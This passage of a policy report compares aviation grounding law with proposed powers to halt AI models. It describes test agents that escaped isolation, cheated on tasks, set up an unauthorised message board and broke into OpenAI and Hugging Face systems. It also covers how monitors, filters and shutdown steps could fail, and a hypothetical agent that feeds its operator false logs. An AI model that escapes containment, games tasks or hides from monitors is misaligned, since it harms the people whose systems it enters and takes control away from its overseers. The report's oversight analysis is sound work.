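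The regulator's choice of rival models for comparison also matters. Once people have downloaded a capable model, nobody can recall every copy, so halting a hosted model with the same abilities achieves little. But if a rival runs only on its developer's servers, the government could halt it too. In the Fable 5 dispute, the comparison with Kimi, whose weights are public, should therefore have counted for more than the comparison with GPT-5.5. To keep the permitted risk from rising with every release, a regulator could also fix its baseline at a particular date or compare each model with what attackers could do without AI.

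### The Hugging Face breach

Baselines are much less help when no malicious user is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet, but without being told to, they got out and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A rival's agents might have done the same, but that would not have made Hugging Face any safer from OpenAI's.

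OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes for the incident. The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks by finding the answers elsewhere, and kept trying on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 198 of the 898 in the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Training had rewarded this kind of cheating, which became more common as training went on. These causes suggest a fault in the model.

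The test environment was also at fault. Its software had flaws nobody knew about, and OpenAI had not switched on the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI later calculated that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had also missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Staff noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but that the run continued.

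The FAA would not have to choose among these explanations, just as it did not have to choose between maintenance and design with the DC-10. A regulator should ask whether the same model would be likely to do the same thing for someone else. If the breach was possible only because of OpenAI's test, the case resembles a missing bolt, and the regulator should act against the operator.

Some evidence suggests the problem extends beyond one model. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data. However, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into the company's infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI measured this reduction itself, and the ratio does not show whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

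On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably have found an unsafe condition in the research model when it ran with tools and without monitoring. The regulator could have limited the model's operation instead of banning it, as an airworthiness directive can do for an aircraft. OpenAI later imposed such a limit on itself by requiring its reasoning monitors on all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

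### What could serve as evidence

The FAA usually finds an unsafe condition after an accident or a report of a defect. AI incidents can lead to similar findings if investigators get the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends giving investigators activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, so that they can tell whether an incident was caused by a flaw in the model, a malicious instruction or a misunderstood request.

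After the Hugging Face breach, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three worked for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. By comparison, the FAA assigned more than 100 investigators to the DC-10 for about a month. Six days may be enough to establish what happened, but it is little time to judge how likely it is to happen again.

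Reporting has started to improve. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Decoder reports that a METR study published in May 2026 documented 44 cases of agents inside four large companies deliberately acting against their users' intentions. To calculate a rate from those cases, a regulator would also need to know how much work the agents had done. Public databases are even less suitable for calculating rates because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they rely on voluntary reports and tend to collect whatever attracts attention.

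Independent tests can measure a failure rate directly, but a low rate doesn't by itself show that a model is safe. If a filter blocked 99 per cent of attempts, slightly below the rate Anthropic reported for its new classifier, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring might catch them long before then, so a regulator would have to test the filter and the monitoring together. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety.

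The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the developer or by firms it has chosen, since a government body tested Fable 5's safeguards. But that body works under agreements with developers, and the Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information that could be used for enforcement against them. The FAA has the same problem with airlines that report their own violations.

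A developer's own risk thresholds mostly measure what a model can do, and a powerful model is not necessarily faulty. This limits their use as evidence of an unsafe condition, even though the developer would find it awkward to dispute them. The thresholds may also be far too high for this purpose. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in total, would fall short of that.

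### A small risk calculation

The Hugging Face breach provides just enough data to attempt to calculate the first half of the FAA's risk formula, which estimates how often a fault will occur.

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. If all of them worked for seven days, they had 8,400 agent-days of exposure. Counting the attack on Hugging Face as a single event gives one break-in per 8,400 agent-days. A company that ran 10,000 such agents for 30 days would have 300,000 agent-days of exposure.

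| Assumption | Expected break-ins in 30 days |
|---|---|
| The agents behave as they did in July | 36 |
| Ordinary safeguards reduce the rate 100-fold, as in OpenAI's tests | 0.36 |
| In addition, ordinary work resembles the July test on only one day in 1,000 (invented) | 0.00036 |

The last estimate is one break-in in about 230 years. The estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, mostly because nobody knows how often ordinary work puts an agent in a situation like the one in July, when its task was hacking and often looked impossible. By comparison, the disputed assumption about 737 MAX crews might have been wrong by a factor of ten.

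Even the July rate is uncertain. The count of 1,200 leaves out any agents in the test that never used the board, and some of those that did may have run for only a few hours. The formula also treats each aircraft as a separate risk, but these agents shared what they found, so doubling their number could more than double the risk.

The second half of the formula is missing altogether. A regulator would need the probability that a break-in causes serious harm, the number of people who depend on the affected systems, and a measure of harm other than deaths, since most break-ins kill nobody. It would need the same figures for the Fable 5 bypass, along with the number of attacks that would not have happened without it.

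Researchers are trying to fill these gaps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk that particular kinds of attack, such as ransomware against small firms, pose without AI, then adds the effect of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws such estimates from historical rates and expert judgement, but notes that no baseline exists for cases in which people lose control of a model. The Hugging Face breach was such a case.

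### Workable now, or arbitrary?

Supporters of an AI version of the test can reply that the FAA does not need the calculation either, since it grounded the MD-11 after a single crash. The Hugging Face breach was also an actual event with detailed logs, and there are identical copies of the model that caused it. A California state agency's November 2026 proposal, reported by UA.News, similarly relies on "compelling evidence" of imminent danger rather than a fixed probability.

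Critics would say that a loose standard works for the FAA because its engineers have decades of accident records and test data, and those who disagree about a pylon can at least measure the same crack. Officials assessing Fable 5 in June could have reached opposite conclusions in good faith, depending on which other models they compared it with. Not everyone would have assumed good faith, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and the two sides were still in court, according to the Atlantic Council. With a standard that loose, a company on bad terms with the government could never be sure that a finding was based on its product's safety.

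The critics are right about cases like Fable 5, where the danger depends on what hackers could do anyway. Their objection is much weaker when a model breaks limits that its developer set, as OpenAI's agents did. Those limits can partly serve the purpose of a certified design, and what rival products can do doesn't excuse breaking them. An agency could start making findings about such breaches now. Before making any finding about misuse, it should announce which models and what date it would use for comparison, because a baseline chosen afterwards could justify almost any decision.

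## Existing and proposed powers to halt an AI model

An agency that finds a dangerous fault in an AI model also needs legal authority to stop people using it. In late 2026 the European Union had that authority over general-purpose models. In the United States, Congress and California were considering several versions but had enacted none, and federal officials had used export controls and informal requests instead.

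### What each power attaches to

The FAA can suspend a certificate only if it has been issued, and an airworthiness directive applies only to a product with a type design, but an emergency order under section 46105(c) requires only an emergency in a regulated field. Most American proposals for halting AI models resemble the emergency order, because no US agency licenses models.

Two companion bills from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar come closer to the FAA's type certificate. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, they would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations until a federal safety review was in operation. They would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Congress would impose the first halt itself, but if the review led to a formal approval, an agency would have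 an approval to suspend.

The EU's power to restrict AI models is most like an airworthiness directive. The EU regulates the companies that supply models, though it does not license the models themselves, and it can test a particular model before restricting it.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) imposes duties on providers, the companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, and extra duties if a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm across the EU. Under Article 93, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce such requests since August 2026.

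Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether it complies with the Act, if the provider's documents have not settled this, or to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission may request measures to reduce it.

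Article 93 requires an evaluation only for those milder measures. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model need only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could therefore argue that it may skip the evaluation in an emergency, but it would then have to defend the halt without the evidence an evaluation would have produced.

The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and close the case. The Commerce Department also obtained commitments when it ended its controls on Fable 5, but only by private letter.

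A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 93 sets no emergency timetable and no date on which a restriction lapses.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, they called export law an awkward tool for restricting models and said 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

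The text published by Lieu's office, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act on determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
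- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

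*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because it requires that a covered incident has already happened. The FAA grounded the DC-10 because it resembled the MD-11, but Homeland Security could not halt a model merely because it resembled one that had escaped. A bypass like the one in Fable 5 would not be enough by itself either, since a person who tricks a model into writing attack code has not made it sabotage, conceal or pursue anything.

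In another respect the trigger is very broad, because the last item on the list has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. A court would be unlikely to uphold a shutdown for that, since the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate to the incident, but for this item that requirement is the bill's only limit based on severity.

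The bill might not cover the incident that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The Secretary could answer the first point, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. The second point is harder to answer. Congress could settle both by covering any system that acts on outside computers without permission.

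The power would apply to a company that offers a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million. The department would revise these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, shut it down altogether or cut off particular users. They would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days.

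After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, by inspection if necessary. The bill does not specify when an order expires or what the company must do to have it lifted.

The penalty for defying an order could be up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million. The higher figure is $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose more by switching it off than by paying the penalty. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and an injunction would probably worry such a company more than the fine. A penalty based on a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, deals better with the problem of companies that earn more than the fine. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 per cent is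 $600 million, or 30 days of the maximum American penalty.

Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before that Congress ended on 3 January.

### California's recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to reconsider the idea, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) dates his release of the results to 18 November. UA.News dates the underlying report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, to 16 November.

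State officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately. A court would then review it, and the developer could ask the court to suspend the order during the review. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order, UA.News reported.

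The California panel's proposal resembles the FAA's emergency order, with several improvements. It specifies how an order should end, which section 46105(c) does not, and it allows for a threat that has not yet caused harm. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and they would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

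None of this is binding until the Legislature acts. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reported.

### Federal proposals of November 2026

On 19 November, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text and wanted to let states adopt stronger rules.

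The same day, Rep. Lori Trahan published a revised summary of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on federal oversight of advanced AI that she had introduced with Rep. Jay Obernolte. The original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the revision would preserve more protective state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the original bill, explained that the bill's emergency authority applies only to "catastrophic risk", which includes 50 or more deaths or serious injuries.

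Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. If the draft had been law in June, Lutnick could not have stopped Fable 5 by letter.

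Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a further outline on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed independent safety tests, with government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Requiring a model to pass a test before release is close to requiring a type certificate.

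Any federal bill would also need either a veto override or the signature of the president, who opposed binding AI regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counted at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for it, up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin saw signs that that many Republicans might support kill switches.

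### The powers compared

| | FAA emergency order | EU Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late November 2026 | In force | Enforceable since August 2026 | In a House committee | Need legislation |
| Trigger | The Administrator's opinion that a safety emergency exists | The restriction is necessary and appropriate | A listed incident that has already happened | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
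| Decision-maker | FAA Administrator | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| Addressee | The operators it describes | The model's provider | Companies earning at least $500 million from the model | The developer |
| Speed | Immediate | No emergency timetable | Immediate; asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order | Immediate |
| Duration | Until the FAA lifts it | No set limit | No set limit | Until the imminent danger has passed |
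| Review | A federal court of appeals | The EU courts | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | A court, which could suspend the order |
| Penalty | Includes loss of certificates | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $20 million a day | Not yet set |

### How exact should the trigger be?

*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned post on the trade website Bureau of AI, argues that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement that nobody can measure. The same is true of the trigger for the FAA's emergency power, but courts have had decades to decide what facts can support its use.

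The threshold in Anthropic's draft, foreseeable harm of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, could make the power hard to use. The UPS crash killed 15 people, so the FAA might have struggled to ground the MD-11 under the same test. Baker Botts noted that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused harm on that scale. The power could still be useful because the test concerns foreseeable harm, but a judge with no example to go on would probably ask for a lot of evidence.

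The death thresholds also vary. Ten actual deaths would meet the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, while California law already defines catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, warned that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

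A better trigger would list the kinds of behaviour it covers, as Lieu's bill does, and let officials act when such behaviour is imminent and likely to cause serious harm. Officials would still have to use judgement, but on a narrower question.

### Political misuse

Leicht worries in *Locked Down* that the government's growing control of advanced AI will leave it in the hands of spies or "capricious political appointees". Lieu's bill does little to prevent that. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security and both officials the Secretary must consult. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

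Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict it only on the center's written finding. This would at least make officials produce a technical case before acting. However, both bodies belong to the Commerce Department, so one Secretary would oversee both the finding and the order. By contrast, the NTSB can overrule the FAA partly because it is independent of that agency.

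Anthropic's proposal to require a judge's decision offers stronger protection, and it need not be slow. In June 1979 a judge ordered the DC-10 grounded before the FAA was ready to ground it. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in being hard to shut down, and a judge deciding within hours would rely heavily on the government's account. A reasonable compromise would let officials halt a model for a few days on their own authority and require a judge's approval to extend the halt.

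Officials can also misuse a halt power by not using it, for example to protect a favoured company. Letting both the federal government and California issue orders would reduce that danger, but would also give a second set of politicians the chance to abuse the power.

### Free speech

A developer could argue that a halt order violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers might claim the same protection for a model's weights, and users might claim a right to receive its output. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that block speech before it happens.

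The government could rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). The Supreme Court held in that case that the First Amendment did not stop New York officials from closing an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, since their reason had nothing to do with the books. That reasoning would apply well to an order against an agent that had broken into another company's servers. It would apply less well to the order against Fable 5 because the model's offending conduct was writing text, even if the text was working attack code.

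In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. But Congress had debated that law at length and given the company 270 days to comply. An agency that halted a model overnight would have much less of a record to support its decision in court.

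The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against an order that stops a researcher from publishing weights, and weakest against one that responds to what a model has done to other people's systems. A statute could help address the objection by forbidding halts based on the opinions a model expresses.

### The right to be heard

Under Lieu's bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and if the Secretary did not answer, the petition would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

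As in aviation, the danger can justify acting before a hearing. But the official who made the decision also conducts the first review, and he can reject a request for review by not responding. The bill does not require him to give the company the facts behind his determination, although he must include information about the determination in his report to Congress. He would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it any amount, even though a shutdown could cost it far more than a small fine.

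If the Secretary served written findings with the order and someone outside the department reviewed them within days, that would fix most of this without delaying the order. California's recommendations already include outside review, since a developer could go straight to a court for a temporary injunction.

### The users who depend on a model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that rely on a model. An airline with a grounded aircraft can lease another or fly an older type, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model may not be able to replace it the same day. A sudden halt might itself endanger patients.

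Lieu's bill would require the department to consider options such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version when it writes its rules on shutdown capability. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The section on emergency orders omits these considerations and requires only that the Secretary act proportionately, so Congress should repeat them there.

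An earlier version helps only if it does not have the same fault. That is plausible if the new version's training introduced the problem, but less so if both versions tend to deceive their monitors. The department would have to test the replacement, or require its developer to do so, before sending a hospital's work to it.

### Carrying out a halt

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 28 October 2026) argues that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would stop it. The paper examines the last resort, cutting off the electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. It describes six steps someone might try, from least to most drastic.

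| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
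| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal power |
| Cut the power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the system running, or it moves to computers abroad |

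Backup power can keep data centres running after they lose their connection to the grid, as happened in two recent events cited in the paper. Finding the right data centre may also be difficult, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more sites can do it. The paper acknowledges that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it.

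This criticism of the proposals is somewhat overstated. Lieu's bill, published three months earlier, would require companies to keep a working shutdown capability and the government to check that companies had used it. California's later recommendations also call for developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. These measures may be enough for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within about five hours.

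But the paper's main example shows the limits of both plans. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. Ordering the developer to use its kill switch would achieve nothing, because it controls neither the agent nor the hardware. The firm could switch the agent off, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to a firm that earned less than $500 million from the technology.

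An AI halt law could avoid this problem by binding any company that runs the model, as the FAA binds aircraft operators, and the data centre that rents machines to that company. The order would have to describe the model precisely enough for a data centre manager to know what to switch off, even if the company had adapted and renamed it.

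## Naming the product: applicability statements and AI model versions

Every airworthiness directive contains an applicability statement, the paragraph that specifies which products it covers. If the statement is too narrow, some dangerous aircraft keep flying, and if it is too broad, safe ones stay on the ground. The FAA can write these statements quickly because certification has already given each design a name and each aircraft a serial number. AI developers choose their own names for their models and can change the underlying model while keeping the name.

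### Models, serial numbers and parts

For an aircraft, engine or propeller, the FAA identifies the product from its type certificate data sheet, which lists the approved models. One of the agency's sample applicability statements covers the Hawker Beechcraft 1900, 1900C and 1900D, "certificated in any category". The quoted phrase means that the statement applies whatever type of airworthiness certificate an aircraft has. If a statement lists no serial numbers, it covers every aircraft of the model.

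Serial numbers let the FAA apply a directive to only part of a production run. A 2003 directive on the Learjet 60 applied to aircraft 60-001 to 60-145, according to AviationPros' *The Anatomy of an AD*, which warned that applicability statements vary by writer and can confuse owners. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (2016) explains that the agency leaves out new aircraft if the manufacturer removed the fault from them before the FAA issued the directive.

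The FAA can also name a part or a software version. For example, it required airlines to install particular versions of the flight control software on Airbus A350s and prohibited earlier ones (FAA, 2025).

### Altered aircraft

Sections 39.15 and 39.17 of the Code of Federal Regulations keep an altered aircraft under a directive unless the FAA agrees to another way of complying. The FAA added these sections in 2002 because some operators had claimed that changing an aircraft's configuration exempted it from a directive, even when the applicability statement plainly covered it. For several years before that, the agency had stated the same rule in a note in every directive. As the FAA explained in 2011, the rule exists because a change does not necessarily remove a fault and can make it worse.

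The industry objected when the FAA proposed to confirm this reading. Some commenters argued that an aircraft repaired under a directive probably had a new type design, so the directive no longer covered it. Others said that a directive about a part could not apply once an operator had lawfully removed the part. The FAA rejected both arguments in 2016.

Under these rules, whoever altered the product must show that the danger is gone. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, because otherwise a company could retrain a dangerous model and say it was now a different one.

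### Similar aircraft with different names

In June 1979, while every US DC-10 was grounded, airlines including Air New Zealand argued that the FAA should let the series 30 and series 40 fly. Inspectors had reported cracked pylon mounts in eight aircraft, all series 10, including the one that crashed in Chicago. NZPA-Reuter's *DC10 pylons 'the same'* (1979) reports that the FAA refused because it thought the designs were similar enough. McDonnell Douglas also objected to the grounding, but its spokesman weakened the airlines' case by describing the mounts on all three series as "essentially the same".

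The airlines had meaningful evidence, because all eight cracked aircraft were series 10. If half the inspected aircraft had belonged to that series, the probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 256. Something about the series 10 was probably different, but it could have been the aircraft's age or the way mechanics had handled them. Only a difference in the mounts themselves would have been a good reason to exempt the other series. If the mounts were the same, a careless mechanic could crack one on a series 30 just as easily.

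The FAA reasoned the same way in November 2025, when it extended the MD-11 grounding to nine MD-10 and DC-10 models with similar pylons. The extension added 58 aircraft to the FAA's count. Ryan, in *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*, reported from flight-tracking data that it would affect only eight in practice, presumably because most of the rest had stopped flying.

In both cases the FAA compared the part that could fail and gave little weight to the manufacturer's name for the aircraft. A regulator could compare AI models in the same way, but it would first have to know which feature was dangerous.

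### The A320 software directives

The closest aviation precedent for halting one version of an AI model concerns software. After an Airbus A320 pitched nose-down without a command from the crew and briefly lost some height with the autopilot on, Airbus investigated the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert Airbus sent to airlines on 28 November, identified a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of computer, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move by itself and overload the aircraft's structure.

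Earlier software for the same computer did not have the problem, so Airbus told airlines to go back to version L103+ before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day, and the FAA issued its own emergency directive to US owners and operators.

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) listed almost every model in the A320 family and divided the aircraft into two groups. Group 1 had the affected computer and one of several configurations Airbus had specified. Airlines had to replace or modify the computer on these aircraft before flying passengers again. Group 2 was everything else. Airlines could keep flying these aircraft but could not modify one in a way that would put it in Group 1.

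Two aircraft running the same software could fall into different groups, because the grouping also depended on model and equipment. Airbus included all the newer-engined models with L104, but included older-engined ones only if they also had sharklets (upturned wingtips) or a particular function for reducing the load on the wings.

This kept the disruption small for such a common aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the directive covered 2,007 US aircraft but only about 550 might need work, at a labour cost of $255 each. If the FAA had grounded the A320 family by name, it would have stopped more than 1,400 aircraft unnecessarily. At American Airlines, about 340 of roughly 480 A320-family aircraft needed the update, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025).

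Mechanics identified the software by reading the computer's part number. For example, 3945129118 meant the computer had L104, and 3945129117 meant it had L103+. On some aircraft they could upload the older software, and on others they had to swap the computers for ones that already had it. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide still had to be modified (Airbus, 2025).

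Going back to an older version was the right remedy this time, but the newest version is often safer. The FAA had earlier issued a directive to update the same kind of computer to version L97+, which detected blocked sensors better. An agency halting an AI model would likewise have to find out which versions had the fault before telling anyone to update or go back.

EASA's first wording recognised only L103+ as a safe replacement, so an improved successor to L104 would not have qualified. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) corrected this in July by accepting any later computer that Airbus had cleared for installation and that was not an affected one. It also added part numbers to the definitions and placed an aircraft in Group 1 if it had an affected configuration on 29 November 2025. Under the old definition, an aircraft no longer fitted Group 1 once mechanics had removed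 L104, although reinstalling the software was still illegal. An agency can correct wording like this later, as long as the first version stops the dangerous aircraft.

### A sample statement for an AI model

Suppose a company sells a model called Heron 3. An agency finds that since version 3.2, when the model can run commands on a computer, it sometimes turns off the software that records its actions. Using the A320 directives as a pattern, the agency might write:

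> This directive applies to: (a) Heron 3, version 3.2 and every later version; (b) any copy of the weights whose file hash appears in Annex A, whatever its name; (c) any model made by altering the weights in (a) or (b), including by further training or compression; and (d) any other model that the agency lists in Annex B after finding the same fault in it. Group 1 models are those that can run commands on a computer and lack an independent monitor that they cannot switch off. All other models are in Group 2. Nobody may run a Group 1 model or turn a Group 2 model into one. Anyone who has removed the fault from a model may ask the agency to exempt it.

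The four paragraphs identify the model by its name, its files, its training lineage and its measured behaviour. A file hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Exact copies have the same hash, but changing a single number in the weights produces a different one. Training lineage is the record of which weights a developer started from and how it changed them.

The table shows how each method would work by itself in six difficult cases.

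| Case | Name | File hash | Training lineage | Measured behaviour | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update under the same name | Covers it, even if the update removed the fault | Misses it | Covers it, unless the developer trained new weights from scratch | Covers it if someone repeats the test | Dated list of versions and hashes |
| Fine-tuned copy | Misses it if the owner renames it | Misses it | Covers it, even if the training removed the fault | Covers it if someone tests it and finds the fault | Starting weights and later training |
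| Compressed version | Covers it if it keeps the name | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it if someone tests it and finds the fault | Original weights, for comparison |
| Smaller model trained on its outputs | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless lineage includes training data | Covers it if it inherited the fault | Sources of training data |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Covers whichever one the order names | Cannot separate them if the weights are the same | Cannot separate them | Depends on the safeguards in the test | Safeguards and permitted users of each product |
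| Downloaded open weights | Covers copies until someone renames them | Covers exact copies only | Covers altered copies too | Covers exact copies of a tested model; altered ones need a new test | Hosting sites and companies running copies |

### Updates, fine-tuning and compression

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace the weights overnight without changing the model's name. Customers might notice different answers, but they would have no part number to check. If the agency identified the model only by hash, the developer could escape the order with a trivial update.

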